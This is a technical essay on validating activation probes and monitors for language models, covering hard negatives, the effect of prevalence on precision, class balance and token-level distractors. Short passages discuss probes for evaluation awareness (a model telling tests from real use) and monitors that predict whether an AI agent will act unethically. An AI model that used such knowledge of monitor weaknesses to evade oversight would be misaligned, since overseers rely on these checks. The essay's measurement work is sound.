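An experiment by Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, addresses this by changing the training data as well. Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers have looked for it with probes trained on benchmark questions and user requests, but benchmark questions also tend to have a rigid format, such as multiple choice. Devbunova therefore crossed the two properties, partly by rewriting user requests as exam questions. The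 table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests, at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training data | Test, exam format | Test, casual format | User request, casual format | User request, exam format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third groups only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe's answers follow the format almost perfectly. If Devbunova had checked it only on the two groups it was trained to separate, it would have looked nearly flawless. The second probe shows that a linear classifier at the same layer can separate tests from user requests in both formats. But all the user requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and the tests came from other datasets, so the second probe may have learned to recognize the source dataset.

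*Before the Choice* (2026) guards against probes that rely on fixed cues by giving a model two versions of a small world, with the same labels and the same chosen action. In one version, the first of two states on an abandoned path leads towards a reward and the second leads to a dead end. In the other version, these roles are swapped. A probe that favours the same state in both versions therefore gets one of them wrong.

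Similar negatives can also distinguish between methods that otherwise score about the same. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, Wu, Arora and colleagues built hard negatives from other senses of related words. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might be a text about a bank that lends money. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) compared detectors on ten of the benchmark's concepts, including a direction in activation space built from minimal-pair sentences and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. With all negatives, the direction's AUROC was 0.892 and the oracle's was 0.877. With hard negatives only, they fell to 0.856 and 0.756. The oracle's larger drop suggests that it relied more on surface cues, but each concept had only two to eight hard negatives, so the size of the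 gap is uncertain.

The choice of negatives may also affect which concepts researchers think a model represents. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested probes for 17 concepts. For seven of them, the negatives were rewrites of the positive passages with the telltale words removed or replaced. For the other ten, they were separate passages from other sources. Probes for five of the seven scored near chance, while six of the ten had AUROCs above 0.90. Agarwal concludes that the five low scores reflect limits in the models' representations. But the rewrites were mostly used for concepts like causation and negation, and the separate passages for broader ones like academic tone, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the negatives without testing the same concept against both kinds.

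### Why this gives no error rate for a population

The false-positive rate on similar negatives is, at best, the error rate for one subgroup of inputs. To estimate the overall false-positive rate, we also need to know how common that subgroup is. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless near-copies. Such inputs would add less than 0.001 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate if they made up one in 100,000 harmless requests, but between 3 and 5 points if they made up one in 20. We can't tell from the near-copies which frequency is closer to the truth.

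Similar negatives may not represent their own subgroup well either. People who want a recipe rarely ask how to make "a bread", and a probe's error rate on natural requests with a similar structure could be higher or lower than on these examples. Writers who want to expose a weakness also tend to choose the examples that expose it best.

A good score on similar negatives is also limited evidence of what the probe detects. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because failure shows that a model's decision boundary is wrong near the original example, but success can't confirm that the boundary is right, since nobody can label every nearby input.

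The pairs may also contain the wrong contrast. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) used ten pairs of texts for "moral valence" in which the negatives should have been morally neutral. Human raters judged the negatives morally bad, and none of the ten pairs met the study's standard for agreement. A probe can score perfectly by separating good from bad, so a high score would not have revealed the mistake.

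*It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) tested whether choosing correctly between two similar candidates is associated with success in a full search, using models that match images with captions. Across models, the top search result was correct for 52% to 91% of the queries that passed the two-candidate test and for 53% to 86% of those that failed it. Only 14 to 35 queries failed, so the study could have missed a moderate association.

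### Biases that remain after balancing

Critics of balanced datasets object that removing the obvious cues can leave subtler ones that are harder to notice. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show how such cues arise. Suppose a word should occur equally often with positive and negative labels, but whoever collects the data rejects a negative example containing it with probability r. The share of its occurrences with a positive label is then

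1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.2, this is about 56%. In a small hand-built set with 50 uses of the word, we would expect about 28 positives and 22 negatives, a split that could easily occur by chance. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues found many such associations, even for words like "for" and "near", in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They then gave single words to a model trained on SNLI. On average, it assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the words most associated with that label than for the least associated words. Single words are very unnatural inputs, as they acknowledge, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

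Balancing every word wouldn't solve the problem. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four phrases in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, but a model can memorise the four word pairs and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". One could also balance word pairs and longer combinations, but a dataset balanced for every combination up to the length of its longest text leaves nothing to learn.

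Minimal pairs have a version of this problem. Under strong independence assumptions, *Competency Problems* proves that practical edits remove the association between single words and labels only if they flip the label about half the time for each word. The edits to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, flipped the label at a median rate of 43% and removed most of the associations. Every edit to the film reviews flipped the label, and the associations looked about as strong in the edited reviews as in the originals. A validation set should therefore include some small edits that leave the label unchanged.

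Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, go further and argue that balancing training data hides subtle biases, so researchers can't easily study how models handle them. They propose training on examples that follow a bias and testing on examples that break it. To find examples that break a bias in MultiNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, they grouped similar examples and picked out those whose label was in the minority within their group. When they removed these from RoBERTa-large's training data, the model's accuracy on the minority examples in the test set fell from 71.9% to 50.5%. Accuracy on the ordinary test fell much less, from 90.4% to an average of 88.4% across this and two other ways of choosing examples to remove. Removing the same number of training examples at random barely changed either score.

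This evidence supports using difficult validation examples. Reif and Schwartz object to balanced training sets, but they rely on a test set full of counterexamples to reveal a failure that the ordinary test almost missed. Schwartz and Stanovsky also accept that balancing removes some misleading correlations and can improve generalization. *When More is Less* (2023) found that making a disease equally common in the data from two hospitals often improved accuracy for the worst-performing group. When the amount of data was held fixed, balancing reduced that accuracy in only 16% of tasks.

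The objection still limits what a researcher can claim from a high score. A balanced validation set can rule out only the cues that someone thought to balance, and the probe may be using another one. Devbunova's second probe passed the test for format, but a researcher would need user requests from somewhere other than ShareGPT to find out whether it had learned to recognize the source.

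## How the share of positives changes the score

Researchers often validate probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives, whether they drew the negatives at random or chose them to resemble the positives. Chance accuracy on such a set is 50%, and a probe can't score well by always giving the same answer. But most properties are much rarer in natural text, and some of the most common scores depend heavily on prevalence, the share of positives in the set.

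### Precision when positives are rare

Let π be the prevalence, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate. Out of N inputs, πN are positive, and the probe flags πTN of them. The other (1 − π)N are negative, and it flags (1 − π)FN of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels:

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

The table shows what this means for a probe with T = 0.95 and F = 0.01.

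| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 97.00% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 98.60% | 90% |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.65 | 98.96% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.087 | 0.16 | 99.00% | 99.9% |

In a million tokens at the lowest prevalence, the probe finds 950 of the 1,000 positives but also flags 9,990 negatives. Its accuracy still goes up, because nearly all the inputs are now easy negatives. Always answering "no" would be even more accurate. That is true whenever the probe's precision is below one half, because more of its flags are then wrong than right.

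The formula is easier to remember in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π/(1 − π) × T/F.

A flag multiplies the odds that an input is positive by T/F, which is 95 here. On a balanced set the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 95 to 1. When one input in 1,000 is positive, they start at 1 to 999 and end at about 1 to 10.5.

A balanced set can also rank two probes in the wrong order. F1 equals 2T / (1 + T + F(1 − π)/π), so the false-positive rate matters more as positives become rarer. On a balanced set, the probe above has an F1 of 0.97, while a more cautious probe with T = 0.80 and F = 0.0005 has 0.89. When one example in 1,000 is positive, the cautious probe has the higher F1, 0.70 against 0.16.

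*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) shows a similar effect with a single detector of AI-generated images and an ensemble whose false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. If 1% of images are synthetic, the single detector's precision is 0.565 and the ensemble's is 0.128. On a balanced set, the same error rates imply precisions of about 0.99 and 0.94, a much smaller difference.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests monitors that read the first steps of an AI agent's work and predict whether it will end in an unethical act. The benchmark pairs each ethical example with an unethical one, so a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. The smallest language model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, scored exactly 0.667 in all five domains, which suggests that it flagged every example. A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.774, only 0.107 higher. If only 8% of the examples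 were unethical, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.15.

Among the stronger monitors, Gemma3-27B had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on the paired data (0.839 against 0.815). But at a prevalence of 8%, its precision was 0.349, while GPT-5.4's was 1.000. Gemma3-27B missed fewer unethical examples (14% against 31%), so the better choice depends on how serious a miss is. The 8% figure is an estimate of the share of user requests that are malicious, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that models may misbehave at a different rate. If they misbehave less often, Gemma3-27B's precision would be even lower.

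### Scores that survive a change of balance

The true-positive rate T depends only on the positives and the false-positive rate F only on the negatives, so neither changes if we add more of one class. Balanced accuracy, (T + 1 − F)/2, doesn't change either, nor does AUROC, which compares a random positive with a random negative. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) tested six models and found that AUROC stayed almost constant as the share of positives changed, apart from small fluctuations when positives were extremely rare, while F-scores rose with the share of positives.

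These scores stay the same only if the examples within each class remain a fair sample. Deleting 90% of the negatives at random keeps the sample fair. Replacing random negatives with ones that resemble the positives, such as phrases that share two of a target phrase's three tokens, changes the false-positive rate, precision, accuracy and AUROC. Suppose a probe's AUROC is 0.999 against ordinary negatives and 0.70 against similar ones. Its overall AUROC is 0.996 if 1% of the negatives are similar and 0.85 if half of them are. The true-positive rate stays the same at a fixed threshold, but it changes if a researcher resets the threshold to allow 1% false positives among the new negatives.

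Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how well error rates carry over in practice. Their detector was not a probe but a rule that looked for economic announcements in futures prices by flagging sudden large moves. Official calendars showed which flags were right. They ran it on three sets of dates:

| Dates searched | Share with an announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
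| US central bank's meeting calendar | 100% | 1.00 |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 0.91 |
| Business days 6–16 of the month | 10.5% | 0.18 |

The formula predicted a precision of 0.177 on the third set, and the measured value was 0.183. Averaging the first two figures would have given 0.955, but that assumes precision is a fixed property of the detector.

That accurate prediction depended on information the first set didn't provide. The first set had no negatives, so Huang and colleagues couldn't measure a false-positive rate on it and instead derived a rate of 0.361 from the detector's rule. They also used each set's own true-positive rate, which was 90% on the central bank's dates but only about 66% on the third set. With the 90% figure, the formula would have predicted about 0.23. The error rates carried over only roughly between sets, but 0.23 would still have been far closer to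 the true value than 0.955.

*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) trained probes to detect steps of medical reasoning that contain a knowledge error. Such steps made up 36.4% of one test set and 22.1% of another. The paper uses this difference to examine how the probe performs at different prevalences, and sensibly reports one score that depends on prevalence and one, AUROC, that doesn't. But the first set came from questions the model often got wrong, so the kind of question changed along with the share of errors, and this could make even AUROC differ between the two sets.

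Some researchers think AUROC overstates a probe's performance when positives are rare. They prefer average precision, which averages the precision at successive levels of recall. In a simulation in *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, a classifier for a rare class had an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), such gaps arise because the two scores measure different things, not because AUROC overestimates performance. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) also notes that AUROC has the same probabilistic meaning whatever the share of positives.

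A high AUROC can mean little when positives are rare. In a set with one positive and 999 negatives, an AUROC of 0.95 means that about 50 negatives outrank the positive. AUROC is a reasonable score for testing whether the activations separate the two classes. Someone who wants to find rare positives in a large body of text needs precision or average precision, calculated at the natural prevalence.

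Usable information also depends on prevalence, because it can't exceed the initial uncertainty about the label. That uncertainty is 1 bit per example in a balanced set but only 0.011 bits when one example in 1,000 is positive. The yes-or-no flags of the probe with T = 0.95 and F = 0.01 remove about 82% of the uncertainty in the balanced set and 52% in the set with rare positives. So if accessibility means usable information, a property can become less accessible just by being rarer, even when accessibility is measured as a share of the initial uncertainty.

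### A neuron for paper titles

A high F1 can be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues' neuron for the titles of research papers had an F1 above 0.95, which requires a precision above 0.905 even with perfect recall. But the neuron also fired on section titles, and on natural text fewer than half of its activations came from paper titles, so its precision there was below 0.5.

Some made-up figures show how both can be true. Suppose one token in 1,000 belongs to a paper title and two in 1,000 belong to section titles, and the neuron fires on both and on nothing else. Its false-positive rate is 0.2%. In a set of 1,000 paper-title tokens and 1,000 random other tokens, we would expect about two false positives, giving a precision of about 0.998 and an F1 of about 0.999. In a million tokens of natural text, the neuron would fire on 1,000 tokens from paper titles and 2,000 from section titles, so its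 precision would be 0.33.

The negatives in this example are a fair sample of non-title tokens, and the false-positive rate is correct. The score is misleading because the validation set makes title tokens as common as all other tokens combined. A large enough random sample would have exposed the problem, but the researcher would still have had to look at the false positives to learn that they were section titles. After that, a validation set with many section titles is a much easier way to check whether another neuron or probe has the same fault.

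### Correcting a probe's probabilities

The balance of the training set affects a probe's outputs as well. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an input with activations h is positive are

ln[P(1 | h)/P(0 | h)] = ln[p(h | 1)/p(h | 0)] + ln[π/(1 − π)].

The first term on the right compares how common these activations are among positives and among negatives. Prevalence appears only in the second. To move a probe from the prevalence π₀ in its training data to the natural prevalence π, we subtract the old second term and add the new one:

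s′ = s − ln[π₀/(1 − π₀)] + ln[π/(1 − π)],

where s is the output of a logistic probe before its conversion to a probability. For a probe trained on a balanced set and used where one input in 1,000 is positive, the correction subtracts ln 999, or about 6.91. An output of 95% becomes 1.9%, and the probe must originally have given 99.9% for the corrected probability to reach 50%. Only the constant b changes. The weights and the ranking of the inputs stay the same, and so does AUROC.

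The correction depends on the balance of the training data, including any class weights, not on the balance of the validation set. A probe trained on data with the natural prevalence needs no correction for natural text, even if its validation set was balanced. The correction also assumes that the training positives and negatives were fair samples of their classes, and that the probe's probabilities were accurate. This last assumption is the hardest to check, because the decision now depends on whether examples scored at 99.9% are positive 99.9% of the time, and a small validation set provides little evidence about that. Even a threshold that works well at release can become less suitable later.

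A threshold should also reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes on Gemini, they gave a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts, 5 to the rate of missed attacks and 2 to the false-positive rate on hard negatives. Because these weights apply to rates, each one reflects both how bad the mistake is and how common that kind of prompt is. With one dataset of each kind, and leaving out the hard negatives, the false-positive rate counts 10 times as much as the miss rate. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, this would amount to treating a missed attack as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 10 were an attack, the two mistakes would be about equally bad.

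### Imbalance in training

An unbalanced training set is a different issue from an unbalanced validation set and may even improve the probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this with probes for spam in Gemma-2-9b and for dishonest answers in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained each probe on a few positives with either an equal number of negatives or a fixed large number (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the scores, averaged over the five probes that had the highest AUROC with one to ten positives.

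| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

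The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest, and the benefit mostly disappeared on text messages. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave each class equal total weight when training their linear probes, so the extra negatives did not push those probes' outputs towards "no". The extra negatives presumably helped by showing more of the variety among ordinary emails and honest answers, so the experiment supports keeping more data rather than aiming for a particular ratio.

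They tested every probe on equal numbers of positives and negatives so that the imbalance in training would not skew the scores, but neither score depends on the balance of the test set. A test set with more negatives would have given the same expected scores and a more exact threshold for 1% false positives. High recall at that threshold also doesn't mean that most flags would be right. If one example in 1,000 is positive, even perfect recall gives a precision of only 9% at a 1% false-positive rate.

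Class weighting seems to have a fairly small effect on the score. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared weighted and unweighted training on heavily imbalanced data for linear probes that detect unsafe text. On the BeaverTails dataset, weighting raised AUROC by 0.4 percentage points when the probe was used on its original model, but lowered it by 2.1 points when the probe was moved to another model. On Toxic-chat, weighting lowered AUROC by 0.2 points on the original model and 0.9 points on another model.

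Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, varied the class weights for a different purpose. They judge sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many features with only a few active at once, against probes. For 27 concepts, they measured the correlation between the probe's output and the best-matching feature. The correlation fell slightly when they set the weights to imitate training sets with 70%, 80% and 90% positives. This is mildly reassuring, but they reweighted the same examples rather than making either class scarce. A 90% share also moves the log-odds only ln 9, or 2.2, from an even split, compared with 6.9 for a share of one in 1,000.

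Scores that depend on a threshold can drop much more. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) fine-tuned a language model, not a probe, to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Speaking was right at about 13% of the decision points. They scored the model by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for speaking and staying silent. Macro-F1 was 0.455 after training on data with 13% positives, 0.372 with 38% and 0.357 with 50%. AUROC was 0.637 before fine-tuning and 0.66 after training on the data with 50% positives.

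Mendi and Bent conclude that the balanced data shifted the model's threshold without harming its ability to tell the two cases apart. This is plausible, and a log-odds adjustment of about 1.9 is the obvious correction to try. But the 95% interval for the second AUROC runs from 0.58 to 0.74, so a moderate loss of that ability is also possible. Macro-F1 was 0.536 before any fine-tuning and fell even when the training data had the natural prevalence, so a mismatch in prevalence can't explain that part of the drop.

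### The case for equal numbers

The best argument for a balanced validation set is that prevalence is a property of the inputs, not the network. If web text mentioned social security ten times as often next year, a probe's precision would rise, but the network's activations for any given sentence would stay the same. A researcher who wants to know whether the activations distinguish the phrase from other text may reasonably prefer a score that doesn't depend on how common the phrase is.

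Balance also makes accuracy comparable across tasks. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives for each of four concepts, including toxicity and truthfulness. They tried to predict the probes' accuracy from the structure of the computations behind them. If the balance had differed between concepts, some of the variation in accuracy would have come from the datasets. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which probes for invented details in references, cut its data to one negative per positive so that a probe couldn't gain accuracy by always predicting the more common class.

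Researchers can get the same comparability without discarding data by using balanced accuracy, which gives 50% to a rule that always predicts the more common class, whatever the share of positives. Bonás and colleagues could not easily have fixed the balance in advance, because their labels depended on what each language model did. Always predicting the more common class was 99.92% accurate for one model, 87.57% for another and 67.49% for the third, so raw accuracy would have meant something different for each.

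When labels are expensive, using equal numbers of positives and negatives also lets a researcher measure both error rates reasonably well. With 500 of each, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for a true-positive rate of 95% and 0.4 points for a false-positive rate of 1%. A random sample of 1,000 inputs at a prevalence of one in 1,000 would contain about one positive, which is too few to estimate the true-positive rate well. If both classes are fair samples, the researcher can put the two rates measured on the balanced set into the precision formula with the natural prevalence.

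However, an error of 0.4 points is large when the false-positive rate is only 1%, and precision at low prevalence depends heavily on that rate. With 100 negatives, there is a 37% chance of seeing no false positives, which would make the estimated precision 100% at any prevalence. For the probe with T = 0.95, a fixed number of labels estimates precision most accurately with about 43 negatives for every positive. To show with 95% confidence that at least half of this probe's flags would be correct at one positive in 1,000, we must show that its false-positive rate is below about 0.095%. That requires about 3,150 random negatives with no false positives among them.

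## What one-token and two-token distractors measure

A script can collect 3,150 random negatives for a fixed phrase, but nearly all of them will share no tokens with it. A probe is more likely to confuse the phrase with text that contains some of the same tokens. For a two-token phrase, a near miss can match only one token. A three-token phrase also has near misses that match two, which can reveal faults in the probe that one-token matches don't.

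### Counting the matches

The target phrase has three tokens, A B C, and the probe reads the activation at the third position. A one-token distractor matches the target at exactly one position, and a two-token distractor matches it at exactly two. The table gives examples for "World Health Organization", assuming that each word is one token. A blank stands for any token except the target's token at that position.

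| Pattern | Tokens in place | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A B _ | 2 | World Health Assembly |
| A _ C | 2 | World Trade Organization |
| _ B C | 2 | (Pan) American Health Organization |
| A _ _ | 1 | World Cup Final |
| _ B _ | 1 | National Health Service |
| _ _ C | 1 | (North) Atlantic Treaty Organization |

The terms "one-token distractor" and "two-token distractor" are not standard.

Only tokens in the right position count toward a distractor's number. "Health World Organization" contains all three tokens of "World Health Organization" but is a one-token distractor, because only "Organization" is in the right position. A probe insensitive to word order would always give a false positive on it, so a one-token distractor can sometimes be harder than a two-token one. Some evidence suggests that linear probes can distinguish which word fills which role. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language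 Model Representations* (2026), probes recovered the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a single vector, all but one with near-perfect accuracy. The task was simple, with 77 possible subjects and objects and five verbs.

Among the two-token patterns, only A B _ has the wrong token in third place, which is the position the probe reads. Even a probe on the input vectors, before any attention, can tell "Assembly" from "Organization". In A _ C and _ B C the third token is correct, so the probe depends entirely on information that attention has moved there from earlier tokens, as it did for "social security" and "airport security".

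### Why near misses are hard

Early activations can hold something close to a sum of signals for recent tokens. A team at Google DeepMind found this when studying how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. For athletes with two-token names, the team simplified the model's early layers without losing much of its ability to recall the sport. The simplified version added a vector for the surname to a vector for the first name, which attention had copied forward from the previous token. Five MLP layers then turned this sum into the right sport for 86% of the names in a filtered dataset.

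Consider Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball. If a name's activation is just the sum of its two parts, any linear score f must satisfy

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan).

If both real players score above a threshold t, their scores sum to more than 2t. The swapped names' scores have the same sum, so at least one of them must also be above t. A linear probe for basketball players therefore can't accept both real names and reject both swapped ones until the model has processed the tokens non-linearly.

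This limit applies to a property that covers several names. A single phrase is easier to detect, because a probe can add one point for each correct token in the correct position and set its threshold between 2 and 3. It would then detect "World Health Organization" even if the model had never combined the three tokens into one concept. Two-token distractors are still harder to separate from the target than random negatives, because they score only one point below it, while a random negative that matches no tokens scores three points below.

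Later layers gradually change this sum. To measure how much, Google DeepMind's team calculated the distance between the midpoint of the activations for two real names and the midpoint after swapping their surnames. They divided this by the distance they got when they used unrelated, unknown names instead of the swapped ones. The ratio is 0 if the sum is intact and close to 1 if the swapped names are no closer to the real names than unrelated ones are. In the residual stream, it rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6, so the swapped names were still much closer than unrelated ones.

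The team admits that it mostly failed to work out how the MLP layers look up the sport. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A linear probe can add up small contributions from many neurons, so it may still be able to read a phrase when the information is spread out this way.

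Information about the separate tokens also tends to fade with depth. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and its neighbours from one activation vector. In Llama-2-7b, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually over the layers on ordinary text. This accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers of both models at the last token of a well-known name or multi-token word. The pattern was similar for two-token and three-token names.

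Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites information about the separate tokens as it forms a representation of the whole expression. If so, in a later layer, a probe might separate "World Health Organization" from its near misses by a wide margin, while a probe that counts tokens would do badly. But the lower accuracy of Feucht and colleagues' probes doesn't prove that the token information is gone. Those probes selected from the model's whole vocabulary of 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, so a probe for one phrase might still detect a signal that they missed.

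### A model of matched tokens

A simple model of an early layer shows how much the choice of distractor matters. Let m be the number of tokens in their places, and let the probe's score be

s = m + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, so the AUROC of targets against negatives with m matches is

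AUROC = Φ((3 − m)/(0.5 × √2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table also shows how often the probe flags each group at a threshold of 2.5.

| Group | AUROC against targets | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No tokens matched | 0.99999 | 0.00003% |
| One-token distractors | 0.998 | 0.135% |
| Two-token distractors | 0.92 | 15.9% |
| Targets | – | 84% |

Every row uses the same probe and the same activations. A two-token distractor is over 100 times as likely to cause a false alarm as a one-token distractor, which is several thousand times as likely to cause one as text with no match.

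*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this model. In the paper, an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, plus noise. In simulations with random directions, a Gaussian approximation to the interference between features gave a failure rate close to the observed one when failures were rare.

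The same theory gives a rough idea of what a standard deviation of 0.5 means. Suppose the probe adds up the directions for A, B and C, and k other features of equal strength are active. If all the directions are random and have length 1, each of those k features adds noise with a variance of about 3/d, where d is the number of dimensions, so the total standard deviation is about √(3k/d). In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, the standard deviation reaches 0.5 when about 300 other features are active. A trained probe could probably reduce this noise by putting less weight on the most common sources of interference, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

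Another assumption of the model is that a wrong token adds nothing to the score. But Vompa notes that related features, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. If someone replaces "Health" with a related word whose direction overlaps by half with that of "Health", the distractor scores 2.5 on average instead of 2. The AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.76, and the probe flags half of these distractors at the same threshold. Two validation sets containing only two-token distractors can therefore differ a lot in difficulty, depending on which words fill the blanks.

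### In a million tokens

To find the probe's precision in natural text, we need to know how common each group is. Suppose a million positions contain 10 targets, 200 two-token distractors and 20,000 one-token distractors. These counts are invented, but distractors that match fewer tokens will usually be more common.

| Group | Positions | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10 | 8.4 |
| Two-token distractors | 200 | 31.7 |
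| One-token distractors | 20,000 | 27.0 |
| No tokens matched | 979,790 | 0.3 |

About 8.4 of the 67.4 flags are correct, a precision of 0.125. The probe rejects almost all one-token distractors, but they still cause nearly half of the false alarms because they are 100 times as common as two-token distractors.

Neither of the obvious balanced tests gives a result close to this figure. With equal numbers of targets and random negatives, precision is 0.9999. As with the neuron for paper titles, the false-positive rate (here 0.0059%) is correct, and the error comes entirely from making half the examples positive. Measuring that rate would also take a very large set, because a set with 1,000 random negatives has an 82% chance of containing no two-token distractors and a 94% chance of producing no false positives.

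If all the negatives are two-token distractors, the balanced test gives a precision of 0.84. Its false-positive rate of 15.9% is about 2,700 times the rate on natural text, yet its precision is still nearly seven times the precision on natural text. This is because making half the examples positive raises the measured precision by much more than the harder negatives lower it.

Correcting the hard test only for prevalence makes it underestimate precision instead. Putting its 15.9% false-positive rate into the precision formula with 10 positives per million gives about 0.00005, because this treats every negative as a two-token distractor. A test with the natural ratio of 20 two-token distractors to each target would give 0.21, which is too high because it leaves out the false alarms from one-token distractors.

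The validation set also affects the choice of threshold. Suppose a researcher picks whichever threshold makes the fewest mistakes on a large validation set:

| Validation set | Threshold chosen | Recall | Precision in natural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half targets, half random negatives | 1.58 | 99.8% | 0.003 |
| Half targets, half two-token distractors | 2.50 | 84% | 0.125 |
| Natural proportions | 3.27 | 29% | 0.72 |

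Here the hard set leads to a more sensible threshold than the balanced set with random negatives, even though random negatives are more representative, because the hard set's difficult negatives partly make up for its having too many positives. This is a coincidence of these particular numbers. The threshold for natural proportions makes sense only if a missed target is no worse than a false alarm.

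### When every distractor lacks the same token

A simple script for generating distractors might replace only the last token of each target. Every negative then has the pattern A B _, and a probe that only checks whether the third token is "Organization" gets a perfect score. Adding thousands more distractors from the same script would not reveal that the probe doesn't use the first two tokens.

The next table shows how often four noiseless probes would wrongly flag each kind of distractor. Its last column uses the counts from the previous section, with the distractors split equally among their patterns.

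| Tokens the probe requires | A B _ | A _ C | _ B C | One-token distractors | Precision in natural text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 0.0015 |
| B and C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.13 |
| Any two | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

A validation set with only one-token distractors would miss two of the three faulty probes. Only the _ B C pattern exposes the probe that ignores "World", so on an equal mix of the three two-token patterns, that probe still has an AUROC of 0.83, which could easily be mistaken for a reasonable but noisy result.

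The probe that requires B and C has almost the same precision in natural text as the matched-token probe (0.13 against 0.125), but it doesn't use the third token, while the matched-token probe uses all three and is noisy. The first probe's false-positive rates on the three patterns are 0%, 0% and 100%, while the matched-token probe's rate is about 16% on each. A researcher who wants to improve a probe needs these separate rates, because overall precision doesn't reveal which fault it has.

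Real probes may fall between these extremes, because the tokens may not contribute equally. Suppose A, B and C contribute 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points, perhaps because the signal from an earlier token weakens before it reaches the third position. With the same noise, AUROC is 0.76 against _ B C, 0.92 against A _ C and 0.98 against A B _. The average is 0.89, but a researcher who built only one kind of distractor could report any of these three figures as the score on two-token distractors.

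The choice of missing token can also distort a comparison between layers. At the input, a linear probe can separate targets from A B _ perfectly but has an AUROC of 0.5 on the other two patterns. A set made only of A B _ would therefore suggest that the phrase is fully readable before the model does any processing. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* reports a peak at a later layer with hard negatives and interprets it as a sign that a real concept takes more computation than a surface cue. For a phrase, whether it takes that computation to tell a distractor from a target depends on which token is missing.

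Even when the distractors cover all three patterns, a probe can still use at least one other shortcut, the familiarity of the name. "World Health Organization" is familiar, while a distractor generated by a script, such as "World Copper Organization", usually is not. Google DeepMind's team found that MLP outputs were noticeably larger for known athletes' names than for unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames. A probe might use a similar difference to recognize familiar names in general. Including real names such as "World Trade Organization" among the distractors would test for this. Feucht and colleagues studied token erasure only in entities the models knew, so their results don't show how invented names behave.

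### What the scores say about accessibility

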